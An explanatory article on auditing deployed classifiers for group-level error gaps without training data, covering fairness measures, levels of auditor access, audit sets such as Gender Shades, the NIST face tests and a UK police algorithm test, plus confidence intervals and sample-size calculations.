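# Auditing deployed classifiers for group-level failures without access to the training data

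## The audit problem and what the auditor can see

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applicants into likely payers and likely defaulters, hospitals use them to pick out X-rays that show disease, and employers use them to screen CVs. Developers normally build a classifier by training a model on past cases whose true class they know. A learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the known classes as often as possible. A general-purpose language model can also act as a classifier if it is instructed to answer yes or no, and *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) treats deployed language models this way.

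A classifier is deployed once a company or public body, called the operator, uses it on real cases. An auditor is anyone who tests it from outside the team that built it, such as a regulator, a researcher or a journalist. A group-level audit checks whether the classifier does much worse for one group than for another. A group is a set of people or cases that share an attribute such as sex, skin tone, dialect or true class. Auditors also examine slices, which are any describable subsets of inputs, whether or not they match a recognised social group. Blurred images and very short applications are examples.

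Auditors usually have to work without the training data. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, list trade secrets, privacy and security among companies' reasons for limiting auditors' access. Disclosure does not seem to be improving. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers of large general-purpose models on their openness, found that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, though part of the drop may come from new indicators and newly included companies. Training data was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. Makers of medical devices leave similar gaps. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that public summaries for 95.5% of the AI devices it covers, all cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, omitted the demographic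 make-up of the study population.

### How an average hides a failing group

A hypothetical hospital tool reads chest X-rays and flags patients who seem to have a lung disease, so that a doctor calls them back. An auditor runs it on 10,000 patients whose condition doctors have since confirmed. The tool misclassifies 420 of them, so its accuracy is 95.8%.

Of these patients, 9,000 belong to group A and 1,000 to group B. The tool is wrong for 3% of A (270 patients) and 15% of B (150 patients). B's error rate is five times A's, but B makes up only a tenth of the patients, so the overall error rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 15% = 4.2%. If the tool got every patient in B wrong, its overall accuracy would still be 87.3%.

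Those weights come from the population tested, and they can change. *ProME* (2026) describes this problem as subpopulation shift, in which the proportions of the groups change after deployment while the cases within each group stay the same. If a second hospital bought the same tool and half its patients belonged to B, the tool's accuracy there would be 91%, even though the tool itself had not changed.

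The error rate also lumps together two mistakes with very different consequences. A missed disease delays treatment, whereas a false alarm costs a healthy patient an extra appointment. Splitting each group by true class separates them:

| Group and true class | Flagged | Not flagged | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ill | 1,674 | 126 | 1,800 | 7% |
| A, healthy | 144 | 7,056 | 7,200 | 2% |
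| B, ill | 90 | 110 | 200 | 55% |
| B, healthy | 40 | 760 | 800 | 5% |

The tool misses more than half of the ill patients in B, and it raises false alarms more often there than in A. At A's rates, it would have made 30 errors on B's 1,000 patients, with 14 missed cases and 16 false alarms. It made 150. Of the 120 extra errors, 96 are missed cases and 24 are false alarms. B's accuracy of 85% gives little indication of this, because 80% of B's patients are healthy, so a tool that never flagged anyone would be 80% accurate.

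Real systems fail in this way. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared CheXzero, a model that reads chest X-rays, with board-certified radiologists on 666 images. The model matched or beat the radiologists at detecting three conditions, but its rates of missed disease differed much more between groups than theirs did. On a large American dataset, it wrongly labelled women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients as healthy more often than other patients. On a Spanish dataset, the share of missed cases differed between women and men by more than 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings. The largest gap was 24 points, for multiple nodules, though that figure is based on only 102 cases.

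### The measures and what each one needs

Y = 1 means the patient is ill, D = 1 means the tool flags the patient, and G is the patient's group. The standard measures are conditional probabilities that anyone can read from the table.

The false negative rate is the share of actual positives that the classifier misses, Pr(D = 0 | Y = 1, G). The true positive rate is one minus the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that the classifier wrongly flags, Pr(D = 1 | Y = 0, G). The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the positive decision, right or wrong, Pr(D = 1 | G). A group gap is the difference between two groups in any of these rates.

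| Measure | Group A | Group B | Group gap | Needs true outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 3% | 15% | 12 points | Yes |
| False negative rate | 7% | 55% | 48 points | Yes |
| True positive rate | 93% | 45% | 48 points | Yes |
| False positive rate | 2% | 5% | 3 points | Yes |
| Selection rate | 20.2% | 13.0% | 7.2 points | No |

An auditor has to decide what "positive" means before using any of these measures. One of the labels Yang and colleagues used was "no finding", where a positive result means the patient is healthy. A missed disease is then a false positive, so they switched measures.

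Two of the measures correspond to well-known fairness criteria. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity, which requires equal true positive rates across groups. In the paper's lending example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting it whichever group they belong to. Its stricter criterion, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates. Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires equal selection rates. The hospital tool fails equal opportunity by 48 points and statistical parity by only 7.2.

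Statistical parity is attractive to auditors because they can check it using only decisions and group labels, without finding out who was ill. But it can hold while the failure continues. Suppose the operator, told about the 7.2-point gap, made the tool flag 72 more patients in B, all of them healthy. Both groups would then have a selection rate of exactly 20.2%, and the tool would still miss the same 110 ill patients. Hardt and colleagues objected to the criterion for this reason, and also because a perfect classifier violates it when base rates differ between groups, as they would if disease were rarer in B.

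It is easy to train a model that illustrates the first objection. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) built classifiers that predict whether a person earns over $50,000, and trained some of them to equalise selection rates between men and women. On a standard census dataset, one such model had a selection-rate gap of 0.4 percentage points, so an auditor who checked only statistical parity would have passed it, even though its true positive rates differed by 32 percentage points.

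Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst, also requires true outcomes, and it depends heavily on how the auditor defines the groups. The hospital tool's worst-group accuracy is 85% when the groups are A and B. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) combines each attribute with the true class, which gives four groups like the rows of the first table. With groups defined this way, the tool's worst-group accuracy is 45%. A worst-group figure is hard to interpret without a list of the groups used.

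### What the auditor can see

The least access an operator can give is black-box access, in which the auditor can only send inputs and see the classifier's decisions. For example, the auditor submits an X-ray and gets back "flag" or "no flag". This is enough to compute every number in the tables above if group labels and true outcomes are also available. The constraint is often the query budget, which is the number of inputs that the auditor can afford or that the operator allows.

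Many systems also return a score, which the operator compares with a cut-off to reach a decision. With scores, the hospital's auditor could see whether the 110 missed patients were just below the cut-off, in which case lowering it would catch many of them, or far below it. Scores can also reduce the number of queries an audit needs. For one income classifier, Pitsiorlas and colleagues tested whether the gap in selection rates exceeded a tolerance of 5 points (the actual gap was 9.2). Their test needed an average of 2,349 queries with decisions only, 2,157 with scores, and 708 with logits, the raw numbers that a model converts into scores between 0 and 1.

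However, a test on logits compares the groups' average logits, not the gap in decisions that a regulator would care about. When the same authors audited the same model for equal opportunity, the logit test typically ended without a verdict, while the test on plain decisions reached the correct verdict in 70% of runs.

White-box access adds the model's weights, its internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes an input) and its gradients (how much the output would shift after a small change to an input or a weight). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists what auditors can do with this access, including using gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, studying the model's internal mechanisms, and training it further to bring out dormant behaviour. Yang and colleagues kept the X-ray model's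 weights fixed, fitted a simple statistical model to the activations in its next-to-last layer, and could then predict a patient's sex, age group and, less accurately, race. Radiologists looking at the same images did little better than chance on race. The X-ray model therefore encodes demographic information, but the test does not establish that its diagnoses depend on that information.

An auditor can have documentation without any access to the model, or lack it while holding the weights. Casper and colleagues call access to documentation "outside-the-box" access and include in it source code, training details, internal test results and the training data. Even a plain description of the system's parts can change where an auditor looks for a fault. Cen and Alur give the example of a hiring system that first sorts applicants into job categories and then scores the applicants in each category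 with a separate algorithm. If such a system failed one group, the fault could be in the sorting step, and an auditor who saw only the final recommendations might never suspect it.

The labels for these levels vary between authors. Casper and colleagues use "grey-box" for partial access to a model's internals, such as some activations or output probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the same word for access to deployment logs and configuration without the model's internals. Pitsiorlas and colleagues note that people sometimes call logit access "white-box", even though it reveals no weights. For a reader of an audit report, a list of what the auditor had access to is therefore more useful than the label.

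On present evidence, deeper access probably doesn't help much in measuring a group gap. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and then trained neural networks to estimate each one's gap in average predictions between two groups. Adding access to internal layers cut the estimation error by 0.01 to 0.03, while raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, at least when the estimating network was reasonably large. They argue that the outputs already contain what the auditor needs, because a gap is a difference between two averages of outputs. These were toy classifiers with five input features, and the gap concerned predictions rather than errors, but the argument should carry over to error rates once the auditor has true outcomes. The argument also assumes that the operator returns honest answers.

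Most outside auditors have limited access to the systems they audit. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that external researchers often rely on black-box interaction, while internal teams may see everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that third-party access to the most advanced systems still depends on the developer's discretion. Researchers disagree about whether black-box access is enough, and laws differ on what an auditor is entitled to see.

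### What closed training data take away

Developers usually keep part of the data they collect out of training and measure accuracy on it. An auditor with the dataset could use this labeled test split to quickly compare results by group. Without the dataset, the auditor has to assemble an audit set, which consists of inputs for testing the classifier and whatever labels are available. Public datasets can be used, but the auditor cannot rule out that the developers trained on the same data, and classifiers tend to do better on cases they were trained on.

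The auditor also cannot count how many examples of each group the developers used for training. If they had trained the hospital tool on 90,000 images of A and 300 of B, the shortage of B images would be an obvious possible explanation for the 55% miss rate. The auditor could also use the counts to decide where to look for failures that nobody has thought to test for.

The auditor also cannot run experiments that retrain the model. This is the more serious loss if the auditor wants to know why the tool fails, because it leaves only indirect evidence. Suppose that most ill patients in the training images already had a chest tube, and that the tool responds to the tube more than to the disease. The link between tube and disease would be a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but does not define the class. If ill patients in B mostly arrive untreated, the tool will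 miss them. Someone with the data could test this explanation by removing the images with tubes, retraining the model and checking whether B's false negative rate falls.

An auditor can still measure the error rates without the training data. Once training ends, the model is a fixed rule for turning images into decisions, and B's false negative rate is the share of ill patients in B for whom that rule returns "no flag". The training data shaped the rule but are not part of this definition. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious, meaning that they depend only on the joint distribution of decision, group and true outcome. For two groups and two classes, that distribution comes down to eight numbers, the counts in the first table. Hardt and colleagues also pointed out that in many cases no other analysis is possible, because the training data are not public.

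An auditor with the training data but not the model would be worse off than one with the model but not the data. Cen and Alur explain that one training set can produce many models, depending on the architecture, the learning algorithm and other choices, and these can differ widely in accuracy and fairness. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component. Like a crash test, black-box testing gives evidence about the product people will actually use, in this case the deployed model, however it was trained.

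The auditor does need data from the right population. The 55% figure depends on both the tool and the ill patients in B at this hospital. At a hospital where such patients arrive later, with disease that is easier to see on an X-ray, the same tool might miss far fewer of them. An auditor who uses patients from elsewhere therefore measures a real error rate, but it may differ from the rate among the operator's own patients.

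## Building test data without the training set

An auditor without the developers' data can build an audit set by collecting new cases, reusing public ones, obtaining records of past decisions or making cases up. Some testing bodies also run other people's software on their own data. Much of the best-documented work concerns software that analyses faces.

### Purpose-built balanced sets

An auditor who builds a dataset can make every group large enough to measure. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) did this in *Gender Shades*, a study of commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. About 80% of the people in one well-known face benchmark of the time had lighter skin, and 86% in another. Buolamwini and Gebru instead gathered portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They labelled each person as a woman or a man, and as lighter or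 darker on a six-point scale that dermatologists use. Then they sent the portraits to products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ and counted the errors:

| Product | All | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Face++ made slightly fewer errors on darker men than on lighter men, so an audit that compared only skin tones would have badly understated the error rate for darker women. The African and European portraits might also have differed in lighting or camera quality, which alone could have produced a gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru separately analyzed the portraits from South Africa, whose parliament has both lighter and darker members, and the gap remained.

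*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test with the versions on sale in August 2018. The error rate for darker women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The comparison suggests that public naming pushed the first three companies to act. However, those companies also knew which benchmark they had failed, so their improvement on its 1,270 portraits may overstate their improvement on other faces. The figures from both audits describe products from 2017 and 2018, not current ones.

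Politicians' portraits show adults facing the camera in good light. They can be used to compare four groups under favourable conditions, but they provide little evidence about how a classifier performs on teenagers or security footage. The politicians also did not agree to take part.

Sony AI's researchers tried to solve the problem of consent with FHIBE, a benchmark described in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang et al., 2025). It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas. The participants were paid, agreed to this use of their images and can withdraw them later. They reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry, so nobody had to guess these from their faces. The dataset also records details such as pose, lighting and hairstyle, which an auditor can use to look for reasons why a model performs worse for one group than another.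 Xiang and colleagues found that some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and linked this to the greater variety of hairstyles in that group. They also asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, neutral questions about people's occupations, and some of its answers stereotyped people as criminals or sex workers.

Obtaining consent is expensive, which limits the size of the dataset. Two thousand people are plenty for comparing broad groups, but subgroups quickly become too small when an auditor combines pronouns, ancestry and age.

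### Sealed government test sets

A testing body can keep its images secret and have developers submit their software, which ensures that the developers have not trained on those images. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition this way. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes the tests as free, black-box and open to developers worldwide, with "sequestered" data, and says they are not a certification. Testing runs continuously, and each developer can submit an algorithm every four months.

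NIST tests face recognition algorithms on two tasks. In one-to-one verification, an algorithm gives two photographs a similarity score and declares that they show the same person if the score reaches a threshold. Phones and passport gates work this way. In one-to-many search, the algorithm compares a photograph with a whole database and returns the best matches. Singal (2026), in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, reported that newcomers to the search test must now first reach a minimum accuracy in verification.

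Here, a false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two pictures of the same person. The two errors have different causes, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. False negatives depend heavily on image quality, so a camera that under-exposes dark skin can create a gap between groups that a better camera would remove. False positives differ between groups even when the pictures are excellent, because some algorithms give higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another. Too few images of that group in the training data can cause this.

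*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) found that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by a factor of less than 3. NIST used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people for the study, far more than any outside auditor could collect.

Newer algorithms are much more accurate, but large gaps remain. Grother's slides from June 2026 include results for one verification algorithm, tested at a single fixed threshold on pairs of different men aged 20 to 35 from the same country. It wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of Polish men and 1 in 1,550 pairs of Ghanaian men, roughly 15 times the rate. In a search test with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1 in 500, the actual rate was 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for East European men.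 In September, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that the gaps had persisted in the latest verification results.

A false match rate of 1 in 1,550 adds up over the many comparisons in a search. Suppose a search consists of independent one-to-one comparisons, and the database holds 1,000 strangers from the same group as the person in the photograph. The chance of at least one false match is then 1 − (1 − 1/1,550)^1,000, or about 48%. At the Polish rate, it is about 4%. NIST warns that some search algorithms work differently, so their gaps between groups need to be measured separately.

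A large sealed set also lets auditors measure error rates for smaller subgroups. For one experiment, NIST ran 3.8 million searches on border photographs, balanced by sex, age group and the number of years between the two pictures. Among people first photographed in their early teens and searched for with a picture taken ten years later, an algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of the female subjects and 22.3% of the male ones. Both rates were much lower for people first photographed as adults.

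NIST tests each algorithm as its developer submitted it, on NIST's images and at a threshold that NIST chose. An operator may run an older version at a different threshold, in which case the published results are only a rough guide to the deployed system.

### The UK police algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of Cognitec's search algorithm, which British police use to compare pictures of unknown suspects with custody photographs. The Home Office commissioned the laboratory to test the version in use.

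The testers used photographs of 401 people, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, who had consented to such tests. The database held about 180,000 real custody images, roughly 30,000 for each combination of sex and ethnic group (Asian, Black or White). The testers ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so an audit that checked only this result might have found nothing wrong.

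The problem appeared in searches for people who were not in the database. Any match is then a false positive, and the false positive rate is the share of these searches that return at least one match above the threshold. A lower threshold lets through more matches, right and wrong:

| Person searched for | False positive rate at 0.7 | At 0.8 | At 0.9 | True positive rate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
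| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 0.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 83.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 99.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 90.5% |

The 9.9% false positive rate for Black women is correct only at a threshold of 0.8. It comes from 60 women and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it clearly from the 0.4% for Black men. At 0.9 the false positives disappear, but the algorithm misses more matches, again unevenly across groups. It then finds 87% of the Black subjects who are in the database and 98% of the Asian subjects.

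The official *Summary* (2025) does not give the threshold police used, but it states that at the operational setting the algorithm returned the true match in over 99% of searches. The laboratory measured 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8 and 97.4% at 0.85, which suggests that police used about 0.8 or lower. Police forces also had a reason to keep the threshold low. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that forces had successfully lobbied to use the system despite its known bias, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

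A false positive puts at risk the stranger in the database whose face comes up. Most of these strangers belong to the same group as the person searched for, so the risk still falls mainly on Black women. Trained staff have to review every match before anyone acts on it, but the test did not cover how well they do this.

The Home Office has since bought a replacement algorithm that, according to the official summary, can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. The police had been using old software. The tested version, 5.5, dates from 2020, and Cognitec had since reached 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. An auditor who tested Cognitec's current product would have learned little about the one the police were running. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, works with the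 police on their use of data but had not been told of the bias, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

### When the audit set does not resemble real cases

The main weakness of any audit set is that it may not resemble the system's real cases, for example when an auditor tests the hospital tool on patients from elsewhere. The auditor can easily correct for a different mix of groups, but it is harder to correct for cases that differ from the real ones within each group.

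The laboratory's database contained equal numbers from each group, but police searches do not. To correct for this, an auditor can reweight the results, which means multiplying each group's measured rate by that group's share of the real cases and adding up the products. The table does this at a threshold of 0.8, with arrest figures that the laboratory used as a stand-in for the people police search for:

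| Person searched for | False positive rate | Share in an equal mix | Share of arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 9.9% | 16.7% | 1.0% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 16.7% | 0.7% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 16.7% | 7.2% |
| White women | 0.1% | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| White men | 0.0% | 16.7% | 69.2% |
| Overall | | 3.1% | 0.55% |

Reweighting the results to match the arrest mix lowers the overall false positive rate from 3.1% to about 0.55%, but the rate for Black women is still 9.9%. An operator who published only the reweighted average would hide this failure.

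Reweighting also changes how the false matches are divided among groups. The laboratory calculated that at a threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 37% of the top-ranked false matches if police searched for all six groups equally often, but 9% with the arrest mix. White men would go from 4% to 29%. The mix can also affect which product looks best. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026) reported that rankings of age-estimation algorithms shift with the weight given to different ages.

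None of this helps with kinds of case that the audit set lacks. The 401 volunteers' faces were in focus and filled the frame, while the police usually search with stills from security cameras, phones, dashcams and doorbells. Suppose that 40% of real searches use blurred stills of a kind absent from the test, and that the other 60% have the 0.55% false positive rate above. The overall rate is then 0.6 × 0.55% + 0.4 × r, where r is the rate for blurred stills. If r is zero, the total is 0.33%. If r is 5%, the total is 2.3%, and the test doesn't rule out a higher value. Reweighting requires a measured rate for each kind of case, so the auditor would have to collect some blurred stills to measure r.

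Image size, pose and database size all give reason to expect a high r. Grother's slides show that some algorithms give high scores to pairs of strangers when the images are very small, and that false positives become more common as faces turn away from the camera. The police database also has some 19 million images, about 100 times as many as the test database. If its demographic mix resembles the arrest figures, it contains around 190,000 images of Black women, compared with 30,000 in the test, and each extra image is another chance of a false match. So at the same threshold, 9.9% is probably too low for the real system.

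### Public data and logged decisions

Public labelled data are the cheapest source. Anyone can repeat an audit that uses them, and results for different systems are directly comparable. But the auditor has to accept someone else's choice of people, labels and date. For years, researchers tested fairness methods on the Adult dataset, which contains American incomes from 1994. *Retiring Adult* (Ding et al., 2021) built replacements from more recent census data and found that a trained model's gaps between groups varied considerably from state to state. A gap measured on a single public dataset may therefore not hold in another place or year.

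Logged decisions come from people the system has actually assessed, so test data built from them largely avoid the problem of not resembling the population the system is used on. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) used such records in *Machine Bias*, an early and much-disputed audit of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and looked up who was charged with a new crime within two years. Among defendants who were not charged, the program had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk.

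Logs also have gaps. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and many operators do not record group membership. Auditors sometimes use location as a proxy for group membership. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a retailer whose face recognition system wrongly flagged customers as suspects. Federal regulators noted higher false positive rates in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities, and banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

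Logs also contain only the cases the system has received, and the operator usually decides which of them to release. An auditor who wants to know how the system would treat a rare kind of applicant may have to invent one.

### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two inputs that are identical except for one attribute. The method predates the classifiers it is now used to audit. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 made-up CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, with names assigned at random. Employers responded to 9.7% of the CVs with typically white names, compared with 6.5% of those with typically Black names.

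An auditor can write pairs of inputs that differ only in the group they refer to, then compare the classifier's outputs. In *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) wrote 8,640 short sentences from templates, changing only a name or a word such as "he" or "she", and ran them through 219 programs that rate the emotion in a text. More than three quarters of the programs gave consistently higher scores to sentences about one sex or race, though the differences were mostly small.

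The method is attractive because it doesn't require true outcomes. The auditor doesn't have to know whether an applicant would have been a good employee, because two otherwise identical applicants should get the same answer. If a classifier always gives the same answer for the same input, any difference within a pair must come from the edit.

However, the edit is often a poor stand-in for the group. A name can suggest class or age as well as race, and the classifier may be responding to those. More seriously, a classifier can pass every matched-pair test and still have a large group gap. Suppose a CV screener marks people down for career breaks and ignores names. Swapping "Emily" for "Greg" changes nothing, but the screener will reject women at a higher rate if the women in the applicant pool have taken more breaks than the men. Matched pairs measure only the direct effect of the edited attribute,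 so the auditor needs data from real members of each group to measure the gap between them.

### Generated images and text

Auditors can test a text classifier by swapping a word, but for photographs they use image generators to make matched pairs of faces meant to differ in one attribute. The generator may change more than intended. When asked to make a face more feminine, it may also lengthen the hair, add make-up and widen the smile, because those features appeared together in the generator's training images. If the classifier's answer then changes, the auditor cannot tell which edit caused it.

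In *Towards Causal Benchmarking of Bias in Face Analysis Algorithms*, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) generated series of faces that varied in skin tone, sex or hair length, with everything else held as constant as they could. Human raters then judged every image on the intended attribute and on others, such as age and facial hair, so that the analysis could account for unintended changes. The researchers found that sex, hair length, age and facial hair affected the sex classifiers they tested, but they did not find the effect of skin colour that a comparison of real photographs had indicated.

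That need not contradict *Gender Shades*, because the two methods answer different questions. If a classifier takes short hair as a sign of a man, and darker-skinned women in the audit set have short hair more often, then hair may explain part of the gap, but the women are still misclassified. Real photographs are better evidence of who is affected. Generated ones can help explain why, provided the generator draws all groups equally well. It may not, since generators also learn from datasets in which some groups are rare.

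Human ratings are the most direct check on a generator, but automated checks are cheaper. An auditor can run the original and edited faces through a separate face recognition program to see whether they still look like the same person. The auditor can also pass a photograph through the generator without requesting an edit. If the classifier's output changes anyway, the generator is adding artifacts that affect the classifier.

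Generated or rewritten text needs the same care. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave language models texts in African American English and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English. The models, which included GPT-4, matched the writers of the African American English texts with less prestigious jobs. To check whether the models were reacting to any departure from standard spelling and grammar, Hofmann and colleagues also tested texts with random errors and texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English. These produced the same stereotypes much more weakly.

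## Measuring error gaps between known groups

An auditor with an audit set that includes group labels and true outcomes can easily compute each group's error rate. But each rate comes from a sample, and another sample from the same group would have given a somewhat different rate. Before reporting a gap between groups, the auditor has to check whether chance alone could have produced it.

### How far to trust a single rate

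Suppose an auditor runs the hospital tool on 50 patients from one group and it misclassifies 5 of them. The observed error rate is 10%. A 95% confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit this result, computed by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of audits. The Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, contains every rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

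where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of cases. For 5 errors in 50 cases, it runs from about 4% to 21%. The simpler formula in many textbooks puts p̂ instead of p under the square root, which goes badly wrong when a group has no errors at all. It then gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if 50 cases could prove the tool perfect. The Wilson interval for 0 errors in 50 runs from 0% to 7%.

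The hospital audit has larger samples. The tool missed 110 of 200 ill patients in group B, or 55% (interval 48% to 62%), and 126 of 1,800 in group A, or 7% (interval 6% to 8%). The standard error of the gap combines the uncertainty in both rates and equals √(0.55 × 0.45/200 + 0.07 × 0.93/1,800), or 3.6 percentage points. The 48-point gap therefore has an interval of roughly 41 to 55 points, which is too far from zero for chance to be a plausible explanation.

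Many real groups are much smaller. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of early warning systems controlled by vendors, reports results for 42 people of unknown gender. The true positive rate for this group was 67%, with an interval from 44% to 88%. In a recalibrated version, the group's false positive rate was 29.2% instead of 12.5%. Based on the published rates, this large increase is a difference of only four people, 7 out of 24 instead of 3.

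Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates, for each group size, what share of the group a classifier would have to reject before a test could detect a disparity. A classifier that rejects half of all applicants has a 1 in 16 chance (about 6%) of rejecting all four members of a group by luck, so even total rejection would not meet the usual 5% standard. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes how, as auditors divide people into finer groups, the uncertainty in each gap eventually exceeds the gap itself.

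### How many cases an audit needs

Auditors can avoid most of these disappointments by calculating the sample size in advance. To do so, they need to choose the test's significance level and power. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of declaring a gap when there is none. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a gap of a given size if it exists.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give formulas for the common fairness measures. For two equally large samples with true error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of cases needed per group is

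n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. To tell an error rate of 5% from one of 10%, the auditor needs 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09)/0.0025, or about 432 cases per group. Smaller gaps require many more cases because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Telling 5% from 7.5% takes about 1,470 cases per group.

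If the second group makes up 2% of the population, an auditor who samples at random has to draw about 21,600 people to get 432 of its members. The auditor could stop at about 14,300 draws, with about 286 members of the small group, and have the same power, because the sample would include so many people from the rest of the population that their error rate would be almost exactly known. Either figure is far above the 864 cases needed if the auditor could recruit from each group separately.

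Oversampling a small group in this way distorts the overall average, which the auditor can correct by reweighting, but not the group's own error rate. The samples can also differ in size. Singh and colleagues show that the total sample is smallest when each group's share is proportional to the standard deviation of its measure. In the example, the auditor would take 355 cases from the group with 5% errors and 488 from the group with 10%, only 21 fewer in total than with equal samples.

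The choice of measure often matters more. False negative rates are calculated only from people whose true outcome is positive. If one patient in five is ill, the auditor needs 2,160 patients per group to get 432 who are ill. For a group that makes up 2% of the population, that would take 108,000 random draws. In Singh and colleagues' census example, detecting a 9-point gap in selection rates between white and Black Americans took 855 cases in total, while detecting an 11-point gap in true positive rates took 1,379. For a 0.3-point gap in the share of negative predictions that are correct, the formula gave 846,671.

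Many audits test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance, because nobody expects two rates to match exactly. The auditor might take the tolerance from the standard of care before the classifier was introduced, or from a legal benchmark such as the American four-fifths rule for selection rates. The auditor then subtracts the tolerance from the gap in the denominator of the sample-size formula. Showing that error rates of 5% and 10% differ by more than 2 points takes about 1,200 cases per group, compared with 432 when there is no tolerance.

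### False alarms from testing many groups

An auditor who divides patients by sex, age band and ethnicity can easily end up with 50 groups. If the classifier works equally well for all of them and the auditor tests each group at the 5% level, an average of 2.5 groups will falsely appear to have a problem. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%.

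The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 50 groups is tested at 0.1%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. It also increases the sample needed to distinguish a 5% error rate from a 10% one, from 432 cases per group to about 940, which a small group may not have.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure gives a weaker guarantee but finds more of the real gaps. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged groups that have no real gap. It uses p-values, which measure how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than k/m times the chosen limit, and flags the groups with the k smallest p-values.

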